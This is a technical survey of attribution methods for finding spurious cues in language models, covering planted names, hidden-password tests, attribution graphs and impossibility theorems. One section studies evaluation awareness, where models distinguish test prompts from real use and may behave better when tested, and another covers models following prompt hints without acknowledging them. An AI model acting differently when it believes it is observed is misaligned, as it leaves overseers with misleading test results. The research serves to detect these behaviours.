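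The examples from Eshuijs and colleagues show a mild form of this. In the rating "4/10", HTA gave "10" a higher score than "4". The researchers see this as an advantage because the rating's meaning is clear only once both numbers are known. But the "10" would be the same in "9/10", so a developer who edited only the highlighted token would be testing the wrong one. In words made of several tokens, the highest score fell on average at position 1.69 with HTA, compared with 1.60 for LIME and 1.51 for integrated gradients.

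### Telling planted names from random ones

Eshuijs and colleagues compared HTA with LIME and integrated gradients by how well each method separated planted names from random ones. They scored each of 1,000 positive reviews twice, once with the Bad actor and once with a random name. A name's score was either the maximum or the sum of its tokens' absolute scores.

They measured the separation in two ways. One was the AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen planted name scores higher than a randomly chosen random name. The other was Cohen's d,

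d = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √((σ₁² + σ₂²)/2),

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average scores of planted and random names, and σ₁ and σ₂ are their standard deviations. Cohen's d can distinguish methods that both have an AUROC close to 1. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a d of 3 gives an AUROC of about 0.98, and a d of 6 gives almost exactly 1. With the larger gap, a developer who has to guess a threshold from a few examples is less likely to get it wrong.

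HTA and LIME had similar AUROCs, and both did better than integrated gradients across the range of cue frequencies. HTA did better on Cohen's d. It also took much less compute, since it needs one forward pass and no gradients, while LIME used at least 1,000 passes per review. Unlike LIME, though, HTA requires access to the model's internals.

Integrated gradients may have done badly because GPT-2 is a decoder. *Jacobian Scopes* shows a language model example in which the method gives too much credit to tokens near the start and obscures the decisive word, "Columbia". This is likely because inputs close to an all-zero baseline make the model attend heavily to the first tokens.

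The comparison shows that a planted name scores higher than a random name in the same place, which helps someone who already suspects names. A developer would also want to know how often the planted name outscored words such as "dull" or "superb". The comparison doesn't show this, but Bastings and colleagues' precision measure would. A planted name could reliably outscore other names and still rank far below other words in its review.

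HTA also had an advantage, because Eshuijs and colleagues designed it after finding out how GPT-2 processed these names. A fairer test would use a kind of cue that played no part in the design. They also tried HTA on reviews without planted names, where it picked out sentiment words such as "good" about as often as LIME did and was better at finding the rating "4/10". These results are encouraging, but nobody had established how much the model relied on each of those words.

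### Switching off the heads

If a few heads carry the shortcut, removing their output should weaken it. Eshuijs and colleagues switched off the Label Heads and repeated the accuracy test. The table shows how many points of accuracy the model lost when a contradicting name replaced the original one:

| Reviews | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, with the Bad actor | 19.6 | 0.8 |
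| Negative, with the Good actor | 40.9 | 11.3 |
| Average | 30 | 6 |

The repair hardly affected ordinary classification, changing accuracy on reviews with their original names by at most 0.6 points. Almost all of the remaining loss came from the Good actor. The researchers had located the heads by patching the Bad actor's reviews, so they may have missed some heads through which the Good actor's name affected predictions.

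The repair is good evidence that the model needed these heads for the shortcut, whereas swapping in the circuit had shown only how much of the effect the circuit could reproduce. But switching off heads may not work elsewhere. Eshuijs and colleagues note that later heads can compensate for missing ones, and that more complex cases may need more precise edits to the model.

### Do a few heads carry cues in larger models?

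The evidence for HTA comes from one kind of cue in one small model. As of November 2026, the ACL Anthology's list of Leon Eshuijs's publications includes no later test of the method. However, research on larger models has examined its underlying assumption that a few attention heads carry a cue to the answer.

In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied hints in the prompt, such as "I believe the answer is B", in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained the models to give the same answer with and without a hint, then examined the errors that hints still caused. Replacing the activations of a few known heads with those from the prompt without the hint corrected 60–91% of these errors. Doing the same with random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. Here too a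 small set of heads accounted for most of the effect, although the cue was a hint in the prompt and not a shortcut learned from labelled reviews.

The effect may spread over more heads as models grow. *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) measured how a model's answer to one yes/no question shifts its answer to another. The ten most important heads accounted for the whole shift in the three smallest instruction-tuned models, but only 28–40% of it in models with 70 to 72 billion parameters. If learned shortcuts behave the same way, HTA would need a lower threshold in large models to catch many small contributions, and switching off a handful of heads would leave much of the shortcut in place.

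Switching off heads can also fail to reduce bias in models of moderate size. Alam (2026), in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, used a published scoring method to select sets of heads thought to cause social bias in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. None of the sets reduced the rate of unfair answers when switched off. One set in the Llama model appeared to lower the rate by 12.7 points, but 31% of the model's responses had become unclassifiable. A developer therefore has to check that the model still works before treating a drop in biased answers as a fix.

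A head can also attend to a cue without influencing the prediction much. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) found a head in an image Transformer that focused on text in the corner of the image in 62% of 200 chest X-rays. Switching it off in a diagnostic classifier changed 4.9% of the predictions for these X-rays and 5.2% for the rest. Switching off three such heads together didn't affect these X-rays more than the others either. They conclude that other parts of the network also carry information about the text. The classifier may instead make little use of the text, because when they erased it, they measured where the head attended and not whether the diagnosis changed. Eshuijs and colleagues didn't face this ambiguity, because they had measured the name's effect on predictions before they looked for the heads.

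## Long prompts and test-like wording in large language models

The classifiers above map a short text to one label, whereas a large language model may process thousands of tokens and generate hundreds. This difference changes what the attribution scores explain and how much computation they require, and it makes a single suspicious token harder to notice.

### Choosing the output

A decoder makes a separate prediction for every token it generates, so the user has to choose which predictions to explain. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) explains the first token of the answer, when the model has already processed the whole passage and question. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, explain a whole response y to a prompt x. They keep the response fixed and score its log-probability,

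F = Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

A third option is to score the prompt separately for each output token and add up the scores. Walker and Ewetz (2025) call this row attribution in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*. With gradient times input on log-probabilities, it gives the same result as explaining F, because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives.

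Explaining the whole response can hide a shortcut. If a model answers "The sentiment of this review is negative", only the last word depends on the label. A prompt word that makes the model begin with "The sentiment" could get a higher score than the rating that made it choose "negative". When looking for a shortcut, it is better to explain only the response tokens that express the decision.

Row attribution also misses influence that passes through the tokens the model generates. Suppose the response is "The rating is 4/10, so the review is negative". The word "negative" may depend mostly on the copy of the rating in the response. Row attribution discards scores for generated tokens, so the rating in the prompt may receive a low score for "negative".

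### Why cost grows with the prompt

Scoring tokens by leaving them out one at a time takes about one run per prompt token, and the attention computation in each run grows roughly with the square of the prompt length. A 10,000-token prompt therefore needs ten times as many runs as a 1,000-token prompt, each with about 100 times as much attention computation. Gradient methods need only one backward pass for a chosen output, but computing separate scores for each output token takes one backward pass per output token.

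DeltaTrace takes two forward runs and one backward pass. The second forward run replaces the tokens to be scored with end-of-text markers. The backward pass replaces each operation's derivative with the change in its output between the two runs divided by the change in its input. In the toy model min(1, a + b), if a and b each rise from 0 to 1, their sum rises by 2 and the output by 1, so the slope is 0.5 and each token gets a score of 0.5. Integrated gradients gives the same scores in this example but needs many steps. DeltaTrace's extra memory grows linearly with input length, but its attention arithmetic grows quadratically.

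### A password hidden in essays

*The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether attribution methods can find one relevant sentence in a long prompt. Each prompt contained a system instruction, long stretches of unrelated text, a secret message and a final question. In the paper's example, the message was 'The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is "Yin"', and the question asked for the password.

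They first checked that the model answered correctly, then scored how much each prompt token contributed to the prediction of "Yin". The hit ratio is the share of the total score that falls on the instruction, the message and the question. They averaged this ratio over messages placed between 10% and 90% of the way through the text.

The seven methods included the gradient norm, gradient times input and AtMan, which scales down attention to each token. The others were:

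- attention rollout, which multiplies attention weights across layers;
- TokenSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from sampled sets of tokens;
- TDD, which converts internal vectors into predictions over the vocabulary;
- AT2, which learns from deletion experiments how much weight to give each attention head.

The researchers tested attention rollout only in an initial comparison on Llama 2. The table gives hit ratios in percent for the other six methods and for their own method, Attention Bias Optimization (ABO). Both models have 7 billion parameters.

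| Method | Llama 2, 1,000 tokens | Llama 2, 4,000 | Mistral, 1,000 | Mistral, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal score for every token | 7.5 | 1.9 | 7.2 | 0.7 |
| Gradient norm | 11.5 | 2.3 | 10.2 | 1.2 |
| Gradient times input | 12.2 | 1.7 | 13.6 | 1.8 |
| TokenSHAP | 17.7 | 5.2 | 15.5 | 3.7 |
| TDD | 15.6 | 3.4 | 13.3 | 4.4 |
| AtMan | 19.9 | 4.3 | 20.2 | 3.1 |
| AT2 | 21.2 | 6.6 | 20.4 | 5.6 |
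| ABO | 41.8 | 18.8 | 45.3 | 15.4 |

At 10,000 tokens, every existing method put over 94% of its total score on irrelevant text. Results were similar for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In an AT2 heatmap, much of the misplaced score fell on common function words and punctuation.

These totals make the effect of length look worse than it is. The relevant part stays the same size while the filler grows, so even tiny scores on the filler add up. With AT2 on Mistral, the average relevant token scored 3.3 times as high as the average filler token at 1,000 tokens, and 8.2 times as high at 10,000. This ratio grew for all the methods on Mistral but shrank for some on Llama 2, for example from 3.1 to 2.4 with AtMan. Totals were misleading in a similar way in the soft deletion tests, before Huang and Chan corrected for how much text each method kept.

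The gradient norm distinguished poorly between relevant tokens and filler at every prompt length. On Mistral, its average score for relevant tokens was only about 1.5 times its average for filler, even though it had found nearly every planted token in BERT.

Zhang and colleagues assume that the filler has no effect on the answer, but they could have tested this by deleting it. Filler competes with the message for attention, so a small change to a filler token's embedding can change the probability of "Yin". A gradient on the filler may therefore be correct even though the filler contains no information about the password.

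A developer looking for a cue cares more about whether it ranks near the top than about its share of the total score. Liang and colleagues measured this with Qwen3-8B by counting the relevant tokens among the top-scored 10%. When a question asked about two hidden keys, DeltaTrace found 67% of the relevant tokens, a perturbation method 39% and AttnLRP 21%. With eight keys, the figures fell to 14%, 1% and 8%, while a random selection would find 10% on average. Part of this drop may come from the fixed 10% limit, since eight messages take up more of the prompt than two. The results still suggest that these methods are much worse at finding many scattered pieces of evidence than one or two.

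### Attention Bias Optimization

ABO grew out of an experiment with three contradictory passwords in one prompt. The model tended to choose the first. When Zhang and colleagues increased the attention logits of the second message, the probability of its password rose from about 14% to 40%, and the model's answer eventually changed. Models don't always favour early text, however. In *Integrated Gradients Provides Faithful Language Model Attributions for In-Context Learning*, Datta, Wang and colleagues found generally higher scores for later examples in a prompt.

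ABO searches for the tokens on which such a push helps most:

1. Choose the output token y to explain.
2. Give each input token i a bias αᵢ, starting from a random value. All heads and layers share it.
3. Add αⱼ to the attention logit whenever any position attends to token j, then apply the softmax as usual.
4. Adjust the biases by gradient descent to minimize −log p(y | x, α) + λ Σ σ(αᵢ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).
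5. Use the learned biases as the scores.

The first term rewards biases that make y more likely. The second penalizes large biases, so a token keeps a large bias only if it helps make y more likely. Zhang and colleagues set λ between 0.1 and 1 and ran 50 to 200 steps, depending on prompt length.

The objective has a flaw that Zhang and colleagues don't discuss. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves a softmax unchanged, so if every token has a bias, lowering all the biases by the same amount always shrinks the penalty without affecting the prediction. The objective therefore has no minimum, and the scores depend partly on when the optimization stops. Zhang and colleagues do report that results vary between runs.

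ABO also measures which tokens would support the answer if they received more attention, which may not be the tokens the model relied on. For a negative review that ends in "4/10", more attention to the rating could raise the probability of "negative" even if the model based its answer on the prose.

The best support for ABO comes from tests that deleted the lowest-scored tokens. On questions that require combining facts from long documents, Qwen3-14B still got 51.2% right after losing 95% of the input tokens, compared with 36.2% when AT2 chose which tokens to delete. With half of the tokens deleted, the two methods were almost equal, at 81.7% and 81.2%. In another test, the researchers used the scores to find and blank out words in prompts that led to toxic text. The average toxicity score fell from 0.53 to 0.24 with ABO and to 0.28 with AT2.

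The researchers also corrected 45 of 50 wrong answers to maths problems by increasing attention to an overlooked word, such as "remaining". This shows that attention biases can change a model's reasoning, but it doesn't test the attribution scores, because the researchers chose the words by hand.

### Test or real use?

Some language models can tell whether a prompt comes from a test or from real use, an ability called evaluation awareness. If such a model behaves better in tests than in real use, its test results will be misleading. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, used integrated gradients to find which prompt tokens lead a model to classify a prompt as a test.

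Researchers had a language model write 300 prompts, in test-like and realistic versions. In one realistic prompt, a user adding an exercise to a tutoring app wanted to check the probability of drawing a heart from a deck of cards. The test-like version began with "Task:", listed four options and ended with "Answer:".

They inserted each prompt into a fixed instruction to answer with exactly one word, "Evaluation" or "Deployment". They then scored each token by its contribution to the difference between the logits of these two words at the last position, using a baseline of all-zero embeddings and 50 steps. They set the scores of the surrounding instruction to zero and combined each token's scores over all prompts, leaving out tokens that occurred fewer than three times. They called tokens with high positive scores "promoters" of the answer "Evaluation" and those with strongly negative scores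 "inhibitors".

Singh and Chaudhary ran this analysis on only two Microsoft models, Phi-3 Mini and the larger Phi-3 Medium. In Phi-3 Mini, the top 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the attribution, and the highest scores went mainly to multiple-choice markers and formal task wording. In Phi-3 Medium, the top 5% accounted for about 45%. They conclude that small models match surface patterns while larger ones use the meaning of the whole prompt.

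The spread of the scores is weak evidence of whether a model relies on format or context, because a model could rely on format through many tokens, such as option letters, brackets and line breaks, or on context through a single phrase, such as "our tutoring app". Because only two models were compared, the difference between them may also have causes other than size.

Most of the evidence for a shift from format to context comes from the reasons that six models gave. They had to explain step by step whether a prompt was a test, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model sorted their explanations into categories:

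| Model | Format or artificial-looking content | Reasoning about the purpose, or recognizing a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 96.0% | 1.5% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 90.0% | 4.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 94.0% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.5% | 16.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0% | 32.5% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 60.0% | 37.0% |

The trend is clear in what the models wrote, but Singh and Chaudhary acknowledge that a written explanation may not match the computation behind an answer. Larger models may just be better at writing sophisticated explanations. Even the largest models mentioned format or artificial content in most cases.

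### Is format a spurious cue here?

Whether multiple-choice format is a spurious cue depends on the ideal distribution, by Pezeshkpour and colleagues' definition. Many benchmarks use multiple-choice questions and few users do, so the format is evidence that a prompt is a test. It is a spurious cue only if the task is to recognize a prompt's purpose whatever its format. Format could then mislead a model when a student pastes a multiple-choice question into a chatbot or a tester writes in a casual style.

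Common test data don't separate prompt length from test-like wording. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, found that surface form alone largely separates the two halves of a popular dataset. The test prompts in that dataset are synthetic multiple-choice questions, and the deployment prompts are real user requests. Singh and Chaudhary used the same dataset for their analysis of explanations.

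Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, varied format and purpose separately. She trained linear probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal vectors, on Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the share of prompts that the probes classified as tests:

| Prompts | Trained on benchmarks and ordinary chats | Trained on all four combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
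| Tests in casual format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Real use in casual format | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Real use in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The first probe had learned to use format as a shortcut. The second did much better but may have learned other shortcuts, because all the casual tests came from one dialogue dataset and a language model had rewritten all the real requests in benchmark format. These results also describe only the probes, and the model itself may use other information when it answers.

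### Did editing the prompts confirm the scores?

Singh and Chaudhary used the promoters and inhibitors to rewrite 200 prompts that models had confidently classified as tests. A language model received each prompt with a selection of inhibiting phrases and rewrote it to look like real use. On average across the six models, 48.2% of the answers changed from "Evaluation" to "Deployment". The share was 59.5% for Phi-3 Mini and 48.0% for Phi-3 Medium. When the researchers also shifted the models' internal vectors away from the direction associated with tests, the average rose to 70.6%.

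The edits confirm that wording affects the answer, but they hardly test the attribution scores. The editor had instructions to use realistic names, remove phrases such as "Evaluate the following" and add a setting such as a workplace message, and might have done just as well without the list of phrases. Mudrakarta and colleagues had compared high-scored phrases with low-scored ones, but Singh and Chaudhary report no such control.

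The rewriting also changed format and context together, so it can't show which one mattered. Deleting only the answer options, or adding options to a real request without changing its context, would separate the two. Measuring the logit difference after each edit would also show whether the highest-scoring tokens had the largest effects.

### Scores and ablations in reasoning text

Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, compared scores with measured effects. They gave models stories about moral conflicts and asked whether each story's author was in the wrong. Half of the prompts added "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think." This lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% for a small Gemma 4 model and from 72.3% to 62.5% for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. A keyword search followed by manual checks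 found that Gemma acknowledged the suggestion in only 4 of 500 responses and DeepSeek in 113. Developers therefore can't rely on the written reasoning to reveal such a cue.

The researchers kept each response fixed and compared the model's next-token probabilities with and without the suggestion. They then trained a small network to edit the vectors at a middle layer so that the probabilities under one prompt matched those under the other. They used integrated gradients to score each position's edit by how much it improved this match, with no edits as the baseline.

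To check the scores, they removed one edit at a time and reran the later layers. This differs from deleting a token, because the token stays in the text and only the change to its vector disappears. For each response, they tested the five edits with the largest scores and five random ones, and computed the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if scores and effects have the same order and about 0 if they are unrelated:

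| Basis for the ranking | Gemma, median | DeepSeek, median |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Size of the edit | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| RelP, a method based on LRP | 0.18 | 0.16 |

Integrated gradients did best, but mixing the top five edits with random ones makes a high correlation easier to get, because the two groups probably differ a lot. The correlation was lower when the researchers included every token in ten responses per model. They suspect that most tokens have scores near zero, where noise determines the order. The scores are therefore more useful for finding a few influential positions than for ranking the rest.

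Many high scores fell on line breaks, indentation and words from the question. In Gemma, 29.5% of four-space indent tokens scored in the top 5% of their text. A separate check supported the high scores on such tokens, although they would count as errors in the hidden-password test. The researchers replaced the original model's vectors at the filler and question positions with those from the other prompt, which removed 16.2% of the difference between the two sets of probabilities in Gemma and 19.3% in DeepSeek. Replacing vectors at the same number of random positions had a much smaller effect.

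The two results are compatible because Im and colleagues scored vectors in the middle of the network, where the vector at a line break can already contain information about the suggestion. A developer who sees a high score at a line break should look for the earlier text that the information came from.

### Following influence through generated steps

Attribution graphs are meant to trace such influence through the generated text. Walker and Ewetz call their method CAGE, short for Context Attribution via Graph Explanations. It works with any method that scores the input of a single prediction:

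1. For each generated token, score all earlier tokens, including the generated ones.
2. Set negative scores to zero and divide the rest by their sum, so that each token's incoming scores add up to 1.
3. Put these scores in a matrix A, where Aᵢⱼ is the direct influence of token j on token i.
4. Add up the influence along all paths: Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹.
5. Add the rows of Y for the output tokens to be explained and report the scores of the prompt tokens.

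The sum in step 4 ends after finitely many terms because influence only runs forwards.

In an invented example, a model first writes "The rating is low" and then "negative". The first step depends 90% on the rating and 10% on the review's prose. The final word depends 60% on the first step and, directly, 10% on the rating and 30% on the prose. Row attribution for the final word gives the rating 0.1 and the prose 0.3. CAGE gives the rating 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64 and the prose 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.36. The rating now scores higher than the prose, which shows that the model relies on it as a shortcut.

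Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with row attribution for five scoring methods, including integrated gradients, on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They scored whole sentences to save computation, then deleted prompt sentences in order of score and measured how fast the probability of the original output fell. CAGE did better in all 40 comparisons on maths problems, by 16% on average, and in all 40 on two datasets that required retrieving or combining facts, by 11% on average. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.184 against 0.185 on a measure where lower is better.

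The consistency is impressive, but the result depends on which probability the test measures. If the test measures the probability of the reasoning as well as the final answer, a method that gives credit for the reasoning has an advantage over one that explains only the answer.

A second test added irrelevant sentences to the maths problems and measured the proportion of original sentences that received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the total score. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons. For the simplest deletion method with Qwen 3 4B, the proportion rose from 19% to 44%, so more than half still fell outside the range. The test assumes that every original sentence matters about equally to the model.

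Step 2 is the main weakness for finding spurious cues. Setting negative scores to zero hides cues that count against an output. Rescaling makes each token's incoming scores add up to 1, even if the context hardly affected that token, which can make noise look like influence. But Walker and Ewetz found that dropping either rule made the results substantially worse, since signed scores can cancel or grow as they pass along many paths. A developer can test a suspected path more directly by changing the rating in the prompt, having the model regenerate its reasoning and checking whether the answer changes.

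## What can be proved about inferring reliance from scores

In many of the experiments above, editing the input gave clearer evidence of a shortcut than the attribution scores did. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) helps explain why. It proves that if a class of models is rich enough, a score from integrated gradients or Shapley values is compatible with any behaviour near the input.

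### Reliance as a hypothesis test

The theorem concerns a choice between two hypotheses about a model f, an input x and one feature of that input:

- The model doesn't rely on the feature: the output stays the same when the feature changes by up to δ and everything else stays fixed.
- The model relies on the feature: some such change moves the output by at least ε.

A feature here is a single number, such as one component of an embedding. A more general version covers groups of numbers, such as a token's whole embedding.

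A test looks only at the scores and answers "relies" with some probability. Its sensitivity is the lowest probability of that answer among all models that rely on the feature. Its specificity is the lowest probability of the answer "doesn't rely" among all models that don't. Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for both, and always answering "relies" gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. Every rule that ignores the model has a total of 1, and Bilodeau and colleagues show that tests based on these scores can't do better:

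sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

A test with a sensitivity of 0.9 therefore has a specificity of at most 0.1.

Even a perfect test of reliance wouldn't show that a feature is spurious. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization*, gradients, integrated gradients, LRP, LIME and Shapley values all give non-zero scores to some features that have no statistical link to the label. For example, if x₁ is the label plus noise and x₂ is the noise alone, a model can recover the label exactly by computing x₁ − x₂. The model relies on x₂, so a non-zero score is correct, but x₂ isn't a spurious cue because it doesn't correlate with the label.

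### Opposite behaviour, same score

The theorem applies to every attribution method with these two properties:

- **Completeness:** the scores sum to f(x) − E[f(X)], where X is drawn from a baseline distribution. For integrated gradients this is usually a single input, and for Shapley values it is often the training data.
- **Linearity:** if f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₚ(xₚ), the score of feature j is the score it would get from fⱼ alone.

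This linearity property only concerns models without interactions between features, whereas Sundararajan and colleagues' axiom covers any weighted sum of models.

The result also depends on two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to take values more than δ from its current one, and the baseline distribution must give those values some probability. Second, for any behaviour within δ of the input that the user wants to detect, the class of models must contain the models that behave this way there and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Large enough ReLU networks can represent any piecewise linear function.

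The construction is easiest to see with one feature. Let its value be 1, the baseline 0 and δ = 0.2. Completeness then fixes the score at f(1) − f(0), whatever happens in between. Each row of this table describes a model by its output at four points, with straight lines connecting them:

| Model | f(0) | f(0.8) | f(1) | f(1.2) | Score | Near the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Flat |
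| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Rises |
| C | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Falls |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Flat |
| E | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | Rises |

Small changes to the feature don't affect model A's output but strongly affect model B's, yet the feature has a score of 1 in both models. The same changes affect model E's output as strongly as model B's, but the feature has a score of 0 in model E.

The general proof likewise fixes the function's behaviour near the input, then adjusts the slope of a line further away until the average output over the baseline produces the desired score. With several features, the proof adds up one such function per feature, and linearity ensures that each feature keeps its score.

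The limit on tests follows because A and B have the same score, so a test returns "relies" with the same probability r for both. Its specificity is at most 1 − r because of A, and its sensitivity is at most r because of B.

The proof needs features with more than a few possible values, so it doesn't cover tokens that are either present or masked. But interactions between tokens can cause the same problem. Integrated gradients and Shapley values gave the same scores for all three toy models above, although removing the rating affects each model differently.

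### Querying the model directly

Model A outputs 1 at the input 1.2 and model B outputs 2, so one query distinguishes them. The hypotheses are about outputs on changed inputs, which a query measures directly.

Bilodeau and colleagues also give a guarantee for this approach. Suppose the output never changes more than L times as fast as the input. Their test tries n random changes to the feature and answers "relies" if any of them moves the output enough. It has a specificity of 1 and a sensitivity of

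1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries give a sensitivity of 92%. But the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that have to change together. For ten features and the same settings, a sensitivity of 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries.

A developer who already suspects the rating can easily test it by querying the model, because there are only a few other ratings to try. Searching a long prompt for an unknown combination of tokens is much harder, and attribution scores may still help the developer choose which combinations to try. The result of a query also applies only to the text that the developer edited, and other evidence in that text may hide the model's use of ratings.

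### Beyond the worst case

Sensitivity and specificity, as defined here, depend on the worst model in the class, which a developer might never encounter. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at average cases. One example is the family f(x) = ax² − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. The slope there is 2a − 1. If the baseline has a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.6, the score is 0.4a − 1. The slope and the score have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and 2.5, as it is for about 30% of these models.

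They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They asked whether moving a given feature by up to 10% of its range changed the output more than in 80% of comparison cases. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed about as well as random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

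These experiments used no text, and the features in the image tests were single pixels. Slightly changing one pixel is very different from removing a watermark, just as slightly changing one component of an embedding is different from replacing a word. The results are good evidence that the problem affects trained networks, but weak evidence about how often scores miss a telltale token.

Averaging scores over a dataset doesn't remove the problem either. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, show that a feature can have a Shapley value of 0 on every real example while the model depends on it. Here is a small invented case with these outputs:

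| | Spurious token absent | Spurious token present |
|---|---|---|
| Honest word absent | 0 | 1 |
| Honest word present | 2 | 1 |

Suppose half of the real reviews contain both tokens and the other half contain neither. If hidden tokens are filled in according to their overall frequencies, independently of the visible ones, the spurious token gets a score of 0 in every real review, even though adding or removing it always changes the output by 1.

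Bhattacharjee and colleagues also prove that a small average absolute score does justify ignoring a feature if users first shuffle each feature independently across the dataset. In this example, shuffling creates reviews with only one of the two tokens, where the spurious token scores 0.5. Shuffling real text would mostly produce nonsense, so a high average could reflect how the model treats nonsense. The guarantee is therefore more useful for ruling cues out than for finding them.

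### Two words that occur together

A different difficulty arises when a developer retrains the model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider several equally good models trained on correlated features. Each model f assigns feature j an overall importance φⱼ(f), such as its average absolute Shapley value. They define three properties of a ranking of the features:

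- **Faithful:** it puts j above k whenever φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f).
- **Stable:** it is the same for every model.
- **Complete:** for every pair of features, it puts one above the other.

Here, a ranking is "faithful" if it agrees with the scores, even if the scores misrepresent the model. It is "complete" if it has no ties, regardless of what the scores sum to.

Suppose that a harsh critic called Hartley wrote many of the negative reviews in the training data. He signs his reviews and nearly always calls the film "tedious". The name is a spurious cue and the adjective is honest evidence, but they almost always occur together. Two training runs with different random seeds could produce equally accurate classifiers with these importances:

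| | "Hartley" | "tedious" |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Model 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

A faithful ranking puts "Hartley" first for model 1 and "tedious" first for model 2. A stable ranking uses the same order for both models, and a complete ranking can't leave the two words tied, so no ranking can have all three properties. Caraker and colleagues also checked this proof by computer. It assumes only that, for any two features in a correlated group, some models rank them in opposite orders.

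A developer looking for shortcuts should give up stability, because model 1 relies on the critic's name much more than model 2 does and the ranking should show this. Caraker and colleagues instead recommend averaging the importances over many retrained models, typically 25 or more. If models like these two were equally common, both words would average about 0.5. The averages would fairly summarize what the training procedure tends to produce, but they would hide model 1's reliance on the name. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem is about the whole set of good models and that a single deployed model has a reproducible ranking.

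The result does mean that a developer should repeat the check after retraining. In 50 boosted-tree models trained on breast cancer data, two measurements with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places in the importance ranking 48% of the time. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, swapped only 2% of the time. Rankings are therefore unstable mainly when features are both correlated and about equally useful. *Signal or noise?* reports an average correlation of only 0.52 between attribution maps from heart-trace classifiers trained with different seeds.

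The evidence for text is limited. Caraker and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT on film-review sentences with five seeds and ranked tokens by attention. For 14.5% of neighbouring token pairs, the order differed between models in more than 10% of cases, a threshold passed if just one model ordered the pair differently. They call this result preliminary because attention weights aren't Shapley values and neighbouring tokens aren't necessarily correlated features.

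Pretraining may also prevent the reversal the proof depends on. One exception they list is a training procedure with built-in preferences between features. A pretrained model already represents "tedious" as a negative word and probably has no negative association with "Hartley", so it might rely more on the adjective whichever seed is used for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning with several seeds and then swapping the name in test reviews would show whether this happens.

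### Trained Transformers and planted cues

Neither theorem implies that attribution scores fail on a particular Transformer. Bilodeau and colleagues' result covers every model in a broad class, but training produces only some of those models. Knowing more about the data or the training procedure could rule out the ones that make a test fail.

BERT doesn't strictly meet the assumption about the class of models if the features are the components of its embeddings. Because of layer normalization, adding the same number to every component of a token's embedding leaves BERT's output unchanged. The one-feature construction uses functions of a single component, which can't have this property unless they are constant. A modified proof might still work for BERT, and the exception may not apply to many decoders.

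The gradient norm isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients correctly identify reliance when the changes to the input are small enough. But replacing "zeroa" with another word is a large change, so that result doesn't explain why the gradient norm found nearly all the planted tokens in BERT.

A general guarantee for gradients is also unlikely. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if learning it, in addition to the prediction, reduces the complexity of the set of possible models, measured by how well the set can fit random labels. Gradients aren't informative in this sense if the model could be any differentiable function, because the gradient at an input places almost no limit on the function's values a short distance away. They become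 informative if the model's slopes and curvature are known to be small, or if the explanation is known to hold throughout a neighbourhood of the input. These results are for tabular data, and nobody has shown that fine-tuned BERT models meet such conditions over changes as large as replacing a word.

The gradient norm's success on BERT is therefore an experimental finding about those models. The impossibility theorem covers integrated gradients, yet on the LSTM integrated gradients found more of the planted tokens than the gradient norm did, so the theorem is a poor guide to which method will work best on a given model.

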